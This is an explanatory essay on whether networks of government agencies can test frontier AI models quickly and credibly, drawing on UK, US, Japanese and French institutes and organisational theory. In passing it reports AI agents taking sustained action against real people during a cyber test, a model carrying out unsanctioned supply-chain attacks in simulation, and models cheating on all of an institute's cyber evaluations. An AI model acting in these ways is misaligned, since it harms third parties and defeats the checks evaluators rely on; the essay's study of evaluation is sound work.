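# Can a network of government agencies sustain credible frontier AI evaluation?

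## What does a government need in order to test frontier AI models credibly?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer's safeguards prevent harmful use. Developers evaluate their own models, and since 2023 several governments have tested them too, mostly because they fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or cause damage on its own while carrying out an ordinary task.

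Government testing took shape around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On the second day, according to the British AI Safety Institute's description of its approach, a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models. By July 2026 the international network of safety institutes had ten members, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. "Safety institute" here means any government body or arrangement that tests advanced AI or develops the methods for doing so, whatever its official name. Britain's institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025,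 and the American one, at the standards agency NIST, has had three names.

Governments have organized their institutes quite differently. Britain placed its testers in one unit of one ministry. Japan and France divide the work among their existing ministries, laboratories and security agencies, as does the United States for national security risks. In an interagency network like this, separate public bodies share a task while each keeps its own head, budget and rules. Whether such a network can test fast enough, and with enough authority for its findings to be taken seriously, depends first on what a test involves.

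### One test, from access to report

In autumn 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests and the institute's older account of its procedures show most of the steps in testing a frontier model.

Testers first need access to the model. In Britain, developers can refuse pre-deployment access because UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). American officials also depend on consent. Under an order of June 2026, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times,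 *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The terms of access matter as well as the date. An ordinary customer gets a model that refuses many dangerous requests, which makes it hard to see what the model could do if somebody got past the refusals. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, therefore asks for a "helpful only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse, and for testers to be able to turn safeguards on and off and fine-tune the model (train it further). It also asks for regular technical talks with the company's own evaluators and guarantees that the company will not log the testers' queries, since a developer that could read the test questions might, even by accident, train a later model on them.

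A government also needs a secure setup for testing. UK AISI gives each major company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and limits sensitive information to named lists of staff. Testers now have to contain the model too. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, using internet access that the testers had given them. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which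 language models simulated the entire scenario, so that no action reached a real system.

The choice of tasks runs from cheap to expensive:

- Question sets, which software can grade in bulk.
- Agent tasks such as "capture the flag", in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system.
- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to draw dangerous help out of the model.
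- Human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the testers used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for the model to attack. UK AISI's earlier ranges arranged known weaknesses into a chain. The new one, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that had passed a security design review. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Staff have to build such ranges well before testing. Under the 2024 procedure, they document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they load the model.

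The next stage is running the tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Much of the skilled labour at this stage goes into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs near its best. Poor elicitation produces a low score that falsely reassures people.

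Grading is simple when there is a flag to find, but harder when the model has written three paragraphs on growing a pathogen. For answers like these, domain experts write a rubric, a language model scores the answers against it, and evaluators calibrate this automatic grader against scores from human experts. Even a score that looks sound needs checking, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

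A careless tester could do real harm by misinterpreting results. Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence of a jump in capability, but weak evidence that anyone with a subscription could use the public version to hack a company. The testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes.

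Last, the findings go to ministers and to the developer, ideally in time to change the safeguards. The public hears later. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), and UK AISI published its simulation results on 28 September, though it had run that test before public release. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by 18 November, and the Zero Energy report followed on 1 December. Publication dates are therefore a poor measure of a tester's speed, because they don't show when the company and the government got the results. Testers can also report findings outside their host ministry. UK AISI's directors wrote directly to the prime minister in late November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

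### Why the inputs sit in different agencies

To test frontier AI models credibly, a government needs pre-deployment access to them, specialist staff, computing power, secure facilities and, for the most serious risks, classified knowledge. Few governments have all of these in a single agency.

Skilled staff are the scarcest resource, or close to it. AI companies want to hire the same people who can elicit a frontier model's best performance, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has had to recruit them on lower salaries than the private sector offers. Computing power for one run costs $50, but a full suite needs many runs. UK AISI's researchers found in 2026 that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A poorly funded tester will therefore tend to underestimate what models can do.

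Facilities and clearances belong mostly to security agencies and defence laboratories. Access to an unreleased model is worth stealing, so every additional organisation with a login is another place to check. Evaluators may keep their access indefinitely where nobody has set standard procedures for withdrawing it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an account of workshops that the British defence think tank RUSI held with 39 experts.

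Classified knowledge is the hardest input to move. To tell whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is dangerous or just confidently wrong, a grader has to know the right answer, and states tightly restrict who knows it. Nuclear expertise is held in weapons laboratories, much cyber expertise in signals intelligence agencies, and biological expertise in health and defence research. The founding members of TRAINS, the American taskforce on testing AI for national security, reflect this spread. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institutes of Health, among others.

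These agencies developed for other purposes, and no government is going to duplicate a nuclear laboratory to test AI models, so some sharing is unavoidable. Even UK AISI, the clearest case of a dedicated institute, relied on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it rebuilt its test environment in September 2026. A government can therefore choose only which inputs to put under one manager and who decides when the testers may use the rest.

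### How tight the clock is

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), or about one every twelve days. Earlier in the year, Google released four of its lighter Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, 2026), or roughly one every four weeks.

Set that against the time a test takes. UK AISI's 2024 procedure has tiers, and a worrying result in one triggers the next:

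| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, possibly human uplift studies | Several weeks |

The institute called these tiers a work in progress, and better tools may have shortened them since. If the published times still hold, a light test and its report take up the whole gap between two Google releases. A 30-day American window fits the light and standard tiers one after the other but leaves little or nothing for the elevated tier, which matters most for a dangerous model. Actual testing time can also be shorter than the window. Many developers disclose no duration, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* warns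 that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing.

Counting releases overstates the testing load. Neon scored only one point above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index, and a small update may need only the light tier. But a tester has to test an update to learn that it is small, and a developer's word is a weak substitute. UK AISI has considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar enough to the final model. This would give testers more time, but they would have to decide how similar the proxy needs to be.

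### Five criteria for credible capacity

A government can credibly evaluate frontier models when it does reasonably well on speed, technical competence, authority, independence and continuity. These five criteria apply to both networks and single institutes.

Speed is the time between first access to a model and a finding that the developer and ministers can act on, measured against the release date. A correct result a month after launch still helps defenders prepare, but it comes too late to change the launch.

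A technically competent tester uses tests that measure what they are meant to measure, brings out close to the most a model can do, and reports its own errors honestly. Disclosing a setup error therefore counts partly in a tester's favour. Staff size is at best a rough proxy for competence.

A tester may have legal authority to demand a model or to make someone respond to a finding. Without it, a tester may still have enough standing that companies hand over models and ministers listen. UK AISI has relied on its standing, which proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration reversed the request in October. The interruption lasted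 17 days, longer than the average gap between Google's autumn releases.

Independence means freedom from pressure by anyone with a stake in the results. Developers can apply more pressure when access is voluntary, because a tester that publishes a harsh report needs the same company's next model a few weeks later. Parts of government also have a stake. A ministry that promotes the AI industry may dislike bad news, and a security agency may prefer to keep a newly found capability secret.

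Continuity is the ability to keep testing, with results that stay comparable, through staff departures, budget rounds and changes of minister. Much of an evaluation's value comes from comparing a model with its predecessors. The US center began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was referring to it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These name changes are weak evidence for or against continuity, which depends on whether the people, test suites and agreements survived each change.

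A body can fail on any of these because it lacks money, staff, legal powers or access to models, however it is organised. For example, the 17-day interruption affected a single institute, but a British network with the same lack of legal power would have been just as exposed.

### Four ways to organise the work

Three of the forms below are networks.

- Under shared governance the members run the network together, with no separate manager.
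- Under a lead agency, one member coordinates the others and answers for the result.
- A coordinating body is a separate office set up to run the network. Researchers call it a network administrative organisation.
- A single institute employs its own testers under one head and treats other agencies as suppliers of help.

Real institutes fit these forms loosely. UK AISI is a single institute, and TRAINS has a lead agency, the US center, which chairs it. Japan's J-AISI comes closest to a coordinating body. It has its own director and secretariat, though the secretariat is housed in IPA, a government technology agency that is also a participant (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). France's INESIA is harder to classify, but it leans towards shared governance because it has no single lead and no separate office. Two state bodies, the defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the enterprise directorate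 (DGE), lead it jointly, while four others, including the national measurement laboratory LNE, have the testing expertise (LNE, 2025).

| Institute | Legal form | Host | Members and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Directorate of a ministry | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 30 technical researchers (May 2024) |
| US center | Office within a federal agency | NIST, Department of Commerce | Chairs TRAINS, with participants from more than 10 agencies (May 2026) |
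| J-AISI | Cross-ministry organisation | Secretariat in IPA | 12 ministries and agencies, 5 related organisations (July 2026) |
| INESIA | Grouping without legal personality | None of its own; led by SGDSN and DGE | 4 member bodies (February 2025) |
| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | One host (2024) |
| Singapore | University research centre | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | One host (2024) |
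| Australia | Unit of a ministry | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | One host (2025) |

Member counts are a poor measure of capacity, because a ministry that sends an official to a quarterly meeting counts the same as a laboratory that lends ten engineers. Neither J-AISI's overview nor LNE's announcement gives staff numbers, and the British figure is two and a half years old.

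## Why does sharing work among agencies cost time?

Two engineers in the same office can settle a question about a test in a minute, but engineers at different agencies may need a secure channel, a meeting and someone's permission. The delay to a model test depends on how often work has to pass between agencies and who can hold it up when it does.

### Three kinds of dependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson sorted the ways units of an organisation depend on each other into three types, which Victor and Blackburn (1987) summarise in *Interdependence*. Under pooled interdependence, no work passes between the units, and each makes its own contribution to the whole. Under sequential interdependence, which Victor and Blackburn call serial, one unit's output is the next unit's input. Under reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth, so what a unit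 sends out comes back to it as new input.

A frontier model test contains all three:

| Dependence | Part of a model test | Usual way to coordinate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | A nuclear laboratory, a cyber agency and a health institute each test their own risk area on their own copy of the model | Common rules for formats, scoring and records |
| Sequential | An access agreement, then a secure setup, test runs, grading and a report | A schedule, often with a committee to keep it |
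| Reciprocal | Elicitation and expert grading, where each side changes its work after seeing the other's | Constant contact, preferably in a joint team |

Thompson expected rational organisations to group people in ways that limit the effort of coordination. They would first put reciprocally dependent people together, then sequentially dependent ones, and only after that group people by similarity. Where reciprocal work still crossed group borders, he expected them to set up task forces (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). In an interagency network, people are already grouped by similarity, physicists with physicists and codebreakers with codebreakers, because the agencies existed before the task did.

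When agencies share an evaluation, even a small delay in passing work between them recurs with every round of testing. Suppose that an elicitation specialist works at the testing body and the only physicist allowed to grade the answers works at a weapons laboratory. In each round, the physicist finds a gap in the model's answer, the specialist changes the prompt or the tools, and the model tries again. Ten rounds at half a day each take one working week if the two share a room. If a classified transfer adds two working days to each round, they take five weeks, which is longer than the 30 days that the American order offers. These durations are invented for illustration.

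A network can avoid the delay by giving the laboratory its own copy of the model and its own elicitation staff. This changes the link between agencies from reciprocal to pooled, so they can work separately instead of passing work back and forth. But the network then needs a second elicitation team, and those are the hardest staff to hire.

Victor and Blackburn point out that Thompson's scheme only ranks its three types, so it can't show whether three pooled links need more coordination than one reciprocal link. They also separate dependence from conflict. In their example, a sales manager and a credit manager who must both consider an order depend on each other equally whether the customer is reliable or doubtful, but they clash only over the doubtful one. Similarly, a testing body and a cyber agency may work together smoothly until a model finds a new software flaw that one wants to report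 and the other wants to keep secret.

### The number of links

Staying in contact takes time even when all the agencies agree. Among *n* bodies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. J-AISI brings together 17 ministries, agencies and related organisations, so if each had to deal with every other, they would have 136 links to maintain. If one member acted as a hub and the others dealt only with it, they would have 16. An eighteenth member would add 17 links under the first arrangement but only one under the second.

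The figure of 136 is an upper limit, since most pairs in a large network have little to discuss and a single meeting can bring everyone together. Working through a hub also takes time. Half an hour a week with each of 16 members adds up to eight hours, a full working day. A question from the cyber agency to the nuclear laboratory also has to pass through a third party, who may not fully understand it. That is acceptable for questions about schedules and file formats, but the two agencies' specialists need to discuss elicitation directly.

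### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A clearance is a point at which one body must agree before the work can continue. If 17 bodies must agree and each does so independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all 17 agree is 0.95^17, or 42%. If each agrees with probability 0.99, the chance rises to 84%. For a 95% chance that all 17 agree, each would have to agree with probability 0.997.

The argument comes from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration (EDA) announced that $23 million was available for public works there, which would create about 3,000 jobs. In the main project, the Port of Oakland was to build an aircraft hangar and lease it to World Airways, which in return would hire long-term unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities. O'Toole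 (2011) notes in *The EDA in Oakland* that money had been appropriated, local actors seemed favourable and there was little visible conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". For example, the plan for training workers needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, two federal departments and a Californian state agency. Reviews and negotiations lasted nearly two years, until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the plan in 1968. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points across the programme, which required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement had an independent 95% chance, all 70 would be reached less than 3% of the time. Even at 99% each, the odds would be slightly worse than even.

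The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. O'Toole observes that the two authors fitted their theory to the story afterwards. Oakland's mayor disputed that the programme had failed, and wrote to the *New York Times* that a new terminal and an industrial park had brought more than 5,000 jobs. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, found the rival claims hard to judge because the employment statistics covered five counties. He also thought that the EDA had picked a target with little chance of success, since few of the unemployed had the skills that the projects needed. Some of the trouble that seems to come from joint action may therefore have come from the difficulty of the job, which a single agency would have faced too.

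Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that simply multiplying the chances of approval is too pessimistic, because it assumes that each clearance is independent and gets only one attempt. In practice, officials can try again, and approvals are often correlated. If 16 agencies follow the security service, which has a 95% chance of approving, the chance that all 17 agree is 95% too. A project's leaders can also ask an agency to decide once on a package of tests, and they can begin with the agencies whose approval will sway the rest.

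They can also ask again. If each agency that refuses considers one revised request, with the same 0.95 chance of agreeing, the chance that all 17 agree rises from 42% to 96%.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, was harsher on the model. He concluded that its proof depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. He even suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on each other. The 0.95 used here is also an assumption, so the result for 17 agencies is not a forecast for J-AISI or anyone else.

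However, Bowen's reply helps testers of frontier models less than builders of hangars, because persistence takes time. A programme with six years to run has time to keep asking after several refusals, but a tester with a 30-day window may run out of time before the last agency agrees.

### How approvals use up a 30-day window

Suppose five agencies each need three working days to clear a test plan, and none refuses. If they review it one after another, clearance takes 15 working days, or 21 calendar days. In a 30-day window, that leaves nine days for testing. At UK AISI's published pace, nine days might be just enough for a light test and its report, but not for anything deeper.

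If the five agencies review the plan at the same time, they need three working days, or five calendar days when a weekend falls in between, which leaves at least 25 days. Parallel review is probably the easiest improvement a network can make, because it requires no extra staff and every agency keeps its right to object.

Parallel review can cause delays in two ways. First, it takes as long as the slowest agency. If each agency independently meets the three-day deadline 90% of the time, all five meet it only 59% of the time. Second, agencies that review separately may ask for contradictory changes, which forces a second round. Reviewing in sequence doesn't remove this problem, since the first agency may have to consent again if the fifth demands a change.

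Much of a three-day clearance may be time spent waiting for a reviewer. In a simple model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average job time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If a review takes a day on average and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, a new request waits an average of nine days before anyone opens it. If two reviewers split the load, each is busy 45% of the time and the wait falls to about 0.8 days. Offices that try to keep their specialists fully occupied are therefore slow even when they are willing to share.

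### Why old rules survive

A network has to run each test quickly and also change its tests as models improve. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) describes a trap that can affect these changes. It arises when central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so.

Before agencies set up a joint arrangement, each can act alone if they disagree, so none joins unless the arrangement improves on acting alone. Once the arrangement exists and is difficult to leave, the existing policy continues whenever members disagree. The policy fits less and less well as circumstances change, but a single member that still benefits from it can block a revision.

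Scharpf's evidence came from programmes run jointly by the West German federal and state (*Länder*) governments, and from European farm policy. In regional industrial policy, the German governments had agreed on economic criteria for choosing which areas to subsidise, and most of those areas were rural or along the eastern border. After 1974, recession hit old industrial regions that had been too prosperous to qualify. The governments could not agree to move money there, so the federal government paid for one additional programme after another for regions that depended on cars, steel or shipbuilding, while the original recipients kept their subsidies.

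Formal voting rules did not explain all of this. Specialist ministries stuck to near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority vote. The federal government could legally plan federal highways alone, but it depended on the expertise of the states' highway administrations and still sought their agreement. A lead agency for AI testing could be in the same position. It may have a written right to overrule a weapons laboratory, but using that right is risky when the only qualified graders work for the laboratory.

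Scharpf distinguished two ways of reaching agreement. In bargaining, each member vetoes a proposal or demands compensation unless it will be better off. In problem solving, members look for the best way to reach a common goal and settle separately who pays. Problem solving works much better when circumstances change, but it needs trust and a shared purpose, and in both of Scharpf's cases the members reverted to bargaining.

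For an AI testing network, the existing policy might be a set of tests. Suppose five agencies each own a section of it, with staff and computing time attached, and models have begun to score close to 100% on one section. Replacing that section would help the network, but its owner would lose staff and computing time. If the owner has a veto, the network may keep running an uninformative test, or add a new one and spend more time testing each model.

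The theory probably overstates the difficulty for agencies within one government. Scharpf studied elected governments with their own voters, but ministries usually have a common superior who can end a dispute. That superior has little time, though, and an argument over a grading rubric is unlikely to reach a prime minister. Even for the European Union, *Fritz W. Scharpf, “The Joint-Decision Trap”*, a later chapter on the theory, concludes that it helps explain some, but by no means all, aspects of decision-making.

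Scharpf and Renate Mayntz had also studied German federal ministries in the 1970s and found a milder pattern, which they called negative coordination. One ministry drafts a proposal within its own field, and the others check it only for harm to their own interests. In the alternative, positive coordination, the ministries search through all their options together for the best overall plan. Busy officials have a good reason to avoid this, since five agencies with three options each would have 243 (3⁵) combinations to consider.

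Negative coordination can be quick and still do damage. Suppose the cyber agency deletes the details of a flaw from a draft test report, and the industry ministry deletes a comparison between companies. No agency has refused anything and the report is on time, but the developer may no longer be able to tell from it which safeguard to fix. Counting the days lost to coordination would miss this harm.

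### Partnerships that produce very little

Management researchers Chris Huxham and Siv Vangen gave the name "collaborative inertia" to a problem that many people in partnerships had complained to them about. A partnership can achieve almost nothing, move very slowly, or succeed only after painful effort, even if no member uses a veto.

Organisations join a partnership for different reasons, some of which they don't disclose, and a long discussion of common aims can bring out conflicts that didn't need to be settled. But if the members leave the aims vague, they find it hard to act. People are often unsure who belongs to the partnership, or whether a representative speaks for a whole organisation or only one department. Representatives without the authority to decide have to refer each question back to their organisation, which adds approval steps that aren't in any official procedure. Members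 can build trust through small successes, but they have to rebuild much of it when a key person leaves or an agency reorganises.

Over many years of action research, Huxham and Vangen worked with managers of partnerships, largely in public and community services, and recorded difficulties as they came up. Their work is good evidence of how inertia arises but poor evidence of how much time partnerships lose on average, because it had no matched group of single organisations doing the same work. Partnerships that welcome researchers may also have more trouble than most, or be more willing to talk about it.

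Unlike much of the work agencies share, AI testing has a definite product and a deadline, since somebody must test a given model by a certain date. That should make vague aims less of a problem, but it won't shorten the delay when a representative has to ask permission before answering.

### What money can and cannot speed up

Money is most useful for reducing delays caused by queues and distance. It pays for more reviewers with security clearances, a secure link between two laboratories, a room where both teams can work, and staff for a hub. In the nuclear example above, cutting the transfer time from two working days to half a day would shorten ten rounds from five weeks to two. Money helps less where people are scarce, because a second elicitation team has to come from the same small pool as the first.

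More money does little to remove vetoes. Oakland had funds that it could not spend. The EDA created a task force to speed up the projects, but its Washington staff did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that the task force made anything faster. In Germany, extra federal money got the states to accept new programmes alongside the old ones, but not to change the old rules. Giving a deadlocked testing network a larger budget could likewise lead to more tests without ending the deadlock.

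These delays shrink only when someone changes decision rights: who must agree, who need only be consulted, what silence means, and who settles disputes. If 17 bodies must all agree, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance of full agreement is 42%. If only three must agree and the rest may just comment, it rises to 86%. If silence after three working days counts as consent, the slowest reviewer can no longer hold up the other four. Thompson made a similar point, listed by Nickols, that an organisation in which many people hold power is immobilised unless it has an effective inner circle, and that the full group can ratify compromises but cannot work them out.

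A single institute also has clearances, such as UK AISI's internal review of experiments, but one director can shorten them. A network's coordinator, however, usually has to ask the other agencies to shorten theirs.

Some vetoes justify the delay they cause. An agency that guards nuclear weapons information must be able to stop a disclosure, and its silence should never count as consent, because a secret can't be taken back once it is published. The agency does not need a veto over when a test starts or over the chapter on cyber attacks.

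## When do networks outperform a lead agency?

Once most agencies in a network have given up their vetoes, the network needs another way to make decisions. The members can decide jointly, or they can leave decisions to one member, the lead agency, or to a separate coordinating body. Researchers have compared these arrangements mostly in mental health care, crime prevention and other local services, and have usually found that a strong centre helps. It is less clear when that centre should be a lead agency.

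### Four American cities

In *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, Provan and Milward (1995) compared the systems that cared for adults with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. In each city, dozens of organisations shared the work. To find out whether clients were better off, Provan and Milward asked a sample of clients, their families and their case managers about the clients' outcomes, then combined the answers for each city.

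Providence did best. One large mental health centre there delivered much of the care and coordinated the system, and the state funded it directly. Provan and Milward attributed the result to this central integration, direct outside control, stability and money. They proposed that a network organised around one core agency will do better than one in which many providers have close ties with each other.

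The comparison covers only four cities, and Providence had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell how much of its success came from structure and how much from funding. The results also depended on who was judging, since clients, families and case managers rated the four systems differently, as Kenis and Provan noted in *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance* (2009).

Raab's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness* describes a follow-up study that added four Dutch mental health networks to the American four. The study again linked success to central integration, resources, outside control and stability. But the theory came from the four American networks, so the study is weaker confirmation than one of eight new networks would have been.

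### Which form fits which network

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), went on to propose when each form of management works. They thought that none of the three was best everywhere, and that success depends on how well the form fits four conditions:

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead agency | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderately widespread |
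| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Each form of governance needs trust to be spread differently among the members. Shared governance needs trust between most pairs of members, whereas a lead agency can manage if each of the others trusts it. A coordinating body needs rather more trust among the members than a lead agency does, because they have to supervise it together.

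Provan and Kenis expected shared governance to work best with fewer than six to eight organisations. In larger networks, members either neglect common problems or spend a lot of time coordinating. The number is only a rough guide because it comes from research on small groups of people.

Two agencies can agree on goals and still distrust each other, perhaps because of an old quarrel. When members only partly agree on goals, a lead agency can make decisions that they could not reach on their own, though Provan and Kenis doubted that such a network would last. A coordinating body needs at least some members who care enough about the common goal to sit on its board.

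Network-level skills are those the whole network needs, such as resolving conflicts, checking quality and dealing with funders. The network needs them more when members depend heavily on each other's work or when outsiders make many demands. A lead agency may lack these skills or not want to pay for them. A coordinating body can hire people specifically for these jobs.

### What the four conditions predict for AI testing

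Frontier AI testing seems poorly suited to shared governance. Agencies that guard secrets probably trust a few long-standing partners and hardly know the rest. They may all want to find dangerous capabilities, but they disagree about which findings to disclose. They also have a strong need for common skills, because elicitation and expert grading go back and forth between agencies and because an AI company wants to arrange access and security with one counterpart.

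Size is the one condition that varies a lot. TRAINS and J-AISI exceed Provan and Kenis's rough size limit for shared governance, while INESIA, with six bodies in all, is just about small enough.

The choice between the other two forms is closer. Sparse trust and partial disagreement favour a lead agency, while the need for common skills favours a coordinating body. Provan and Kenis predicted that a form will do worse the more conditions it fails and the further it misses them, but they didn't say how much each condition matters, so their theory can't settle which form is better here.

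The main argument for a separate coordinating office is weak if the lead agency already tests AI models regularly, because that agency has most of the skills the network needs. A standards or industry agency without testers would have to hire them, just as a new coordinating office would.

### Three tensions for whoever runs the network

Provan and Kenis also described three tensions that no form removes.

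Managers must weigh efficiency against inclusion. Shared governance includes everyone, but enthusiasm fades as meetings accumulate, and a few members end up doing most of the work. A lead agency is more efficient, but the other members may lose interest if it mainly serves its own needs. A coordinating body balances the two better because members decide the large questions and its staff handles routine work, though it still favours efficiency.

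A network also needs legitimacy with its members, who must believe that cooperation is worth their time, and with outsiders, who must see a real body that can speak for the whole network. Shared governance is better at earning legitimacy with members, while a lead agency is better at earning it with outsiders. In AI testing, a well-known lead agency may find it easier to get models from companies, but the laboratory whose physicists did the grading may get little credit and send fewer of them next time. Coordinating bodies tend to focus on one group until neglect of the other causes a crisis.

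The last tension is between flexibility and stability. Provan and Kenis considered shared governance the most flexible form because members adjust the rules as they come and go. This seems to contradict Scharpf, who found that German governments that made decisions jointly could not change old subsidy rules. The difference is probably that Scharpf's governments could not leave. A testing network is closer to Scharpf's case because it can't easily replace the only laboratory with nuclear weapons expertise. Shared governance would then give its members little of the flexibility that Provan and Kenis expected.

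### Thirty-nine Safety Houses

The most useful test of these ideas comes from the Netherlands, where criminal justice agencies, municipalities and care organisations have worked together since 2005 to reduce crime through local networks called Safety Houses. Raab, Mannak and Cambré studied 39 of these networks in *Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015). They examined ten in depth, using documents, interviews, observation and a participant survey, and interviewed the network managers of the other 29.

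They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go together with success. They coded each condition as present or absent in each network. The effective Safety Houses were centrally integrated, highly stable and at least three years old. They also had either considerable resources or a coordinating body. *Zijn veiligheidshuizen effectief?* ("Are Safety Houses effective?") (Mannak, Moors and Raab, 2012) describes this body as a neutral coordinator.

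A well-funded network could succeed without a coordinating body, but a poorly funded one could not. Raab and his co-authors concluded that administrative and financial resources can replace each other. That is probably less true of AI testing. A good coordinator can save a lot of staff time, but can't replace computing power or the few people who know how to elicit a model's best performance.

The result calls for some caution. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so 39 networks provide an average of just over one case per combination. For three quarters of the networks, the evidence came from the managers, who may overrate their own work.

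The age limit may exist because members need three years to learn how to work together, or because governments closed or reorganised the networks that were failing. Safety Houses as a group have lasted. Now called Care and Safety Houses, they also work on preventing violent extremism, according to ICCT's *Multi-Agency Working in Practice* (2025).

If the three-year threshold applied to AI testing, J-AISI, TRAINS and INESIA would all still have been short of it in December 2026. Japan launched J-AISI in February 2024, the United States set up TRAINS that November, and France announced INESIA early in 2025. Kenis and Provan argued that it is unreasonable to judge a young network by results that take longer to appear. In health and social services, better outcomes for seriously ill people may take three to five years. But they also thought that a network set up to produce a specific result by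 a specific time should answer for that result. Both points apply to an AI testing network. It is fair to give it a few years to build trust, but even a new network should answer for a report that arrives after the model's launch.

### What later studies found

Later research has complicated the case for a strong centre. *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, a conference paper, found no evidence that centralisation has a positive effect. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness*, a study of 22 neighbourhood networks in Beijing, found several combinations of conditions that worked equally well.

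American education networks challenge Provan and Kenis more directly. *Network Effectiveness in Context* identified three combinations of network characteristics associated with greater student achievement, two of which included decentralised governance. One of those two also included a larger network and fewer resources, conditions in which Provan and Kenis's 2008 theory would favour a strong centre. These networks relied on members learning from each other rather than aligning their systems. That resembles agencies sharing what they learn about separate risk areas more than it resembles several agencies working on one test.

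The broadest check of the 2008 theory is *Modes of network governance revisited*, a 2023 review by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues. They screened 1,357 articles that cited the theory and kept 184 empirical ones. Only six of these considered all four conditions. For coordinating bodies, two studies explicitly supported the prediction, one supported it implicitly, and one had mixed results. A study of lead agencies partly contradicted the predictions on trust and goals. The reviewers, who include one of the theory's two inventors, concluded that all eight of its propositions are still unverified.

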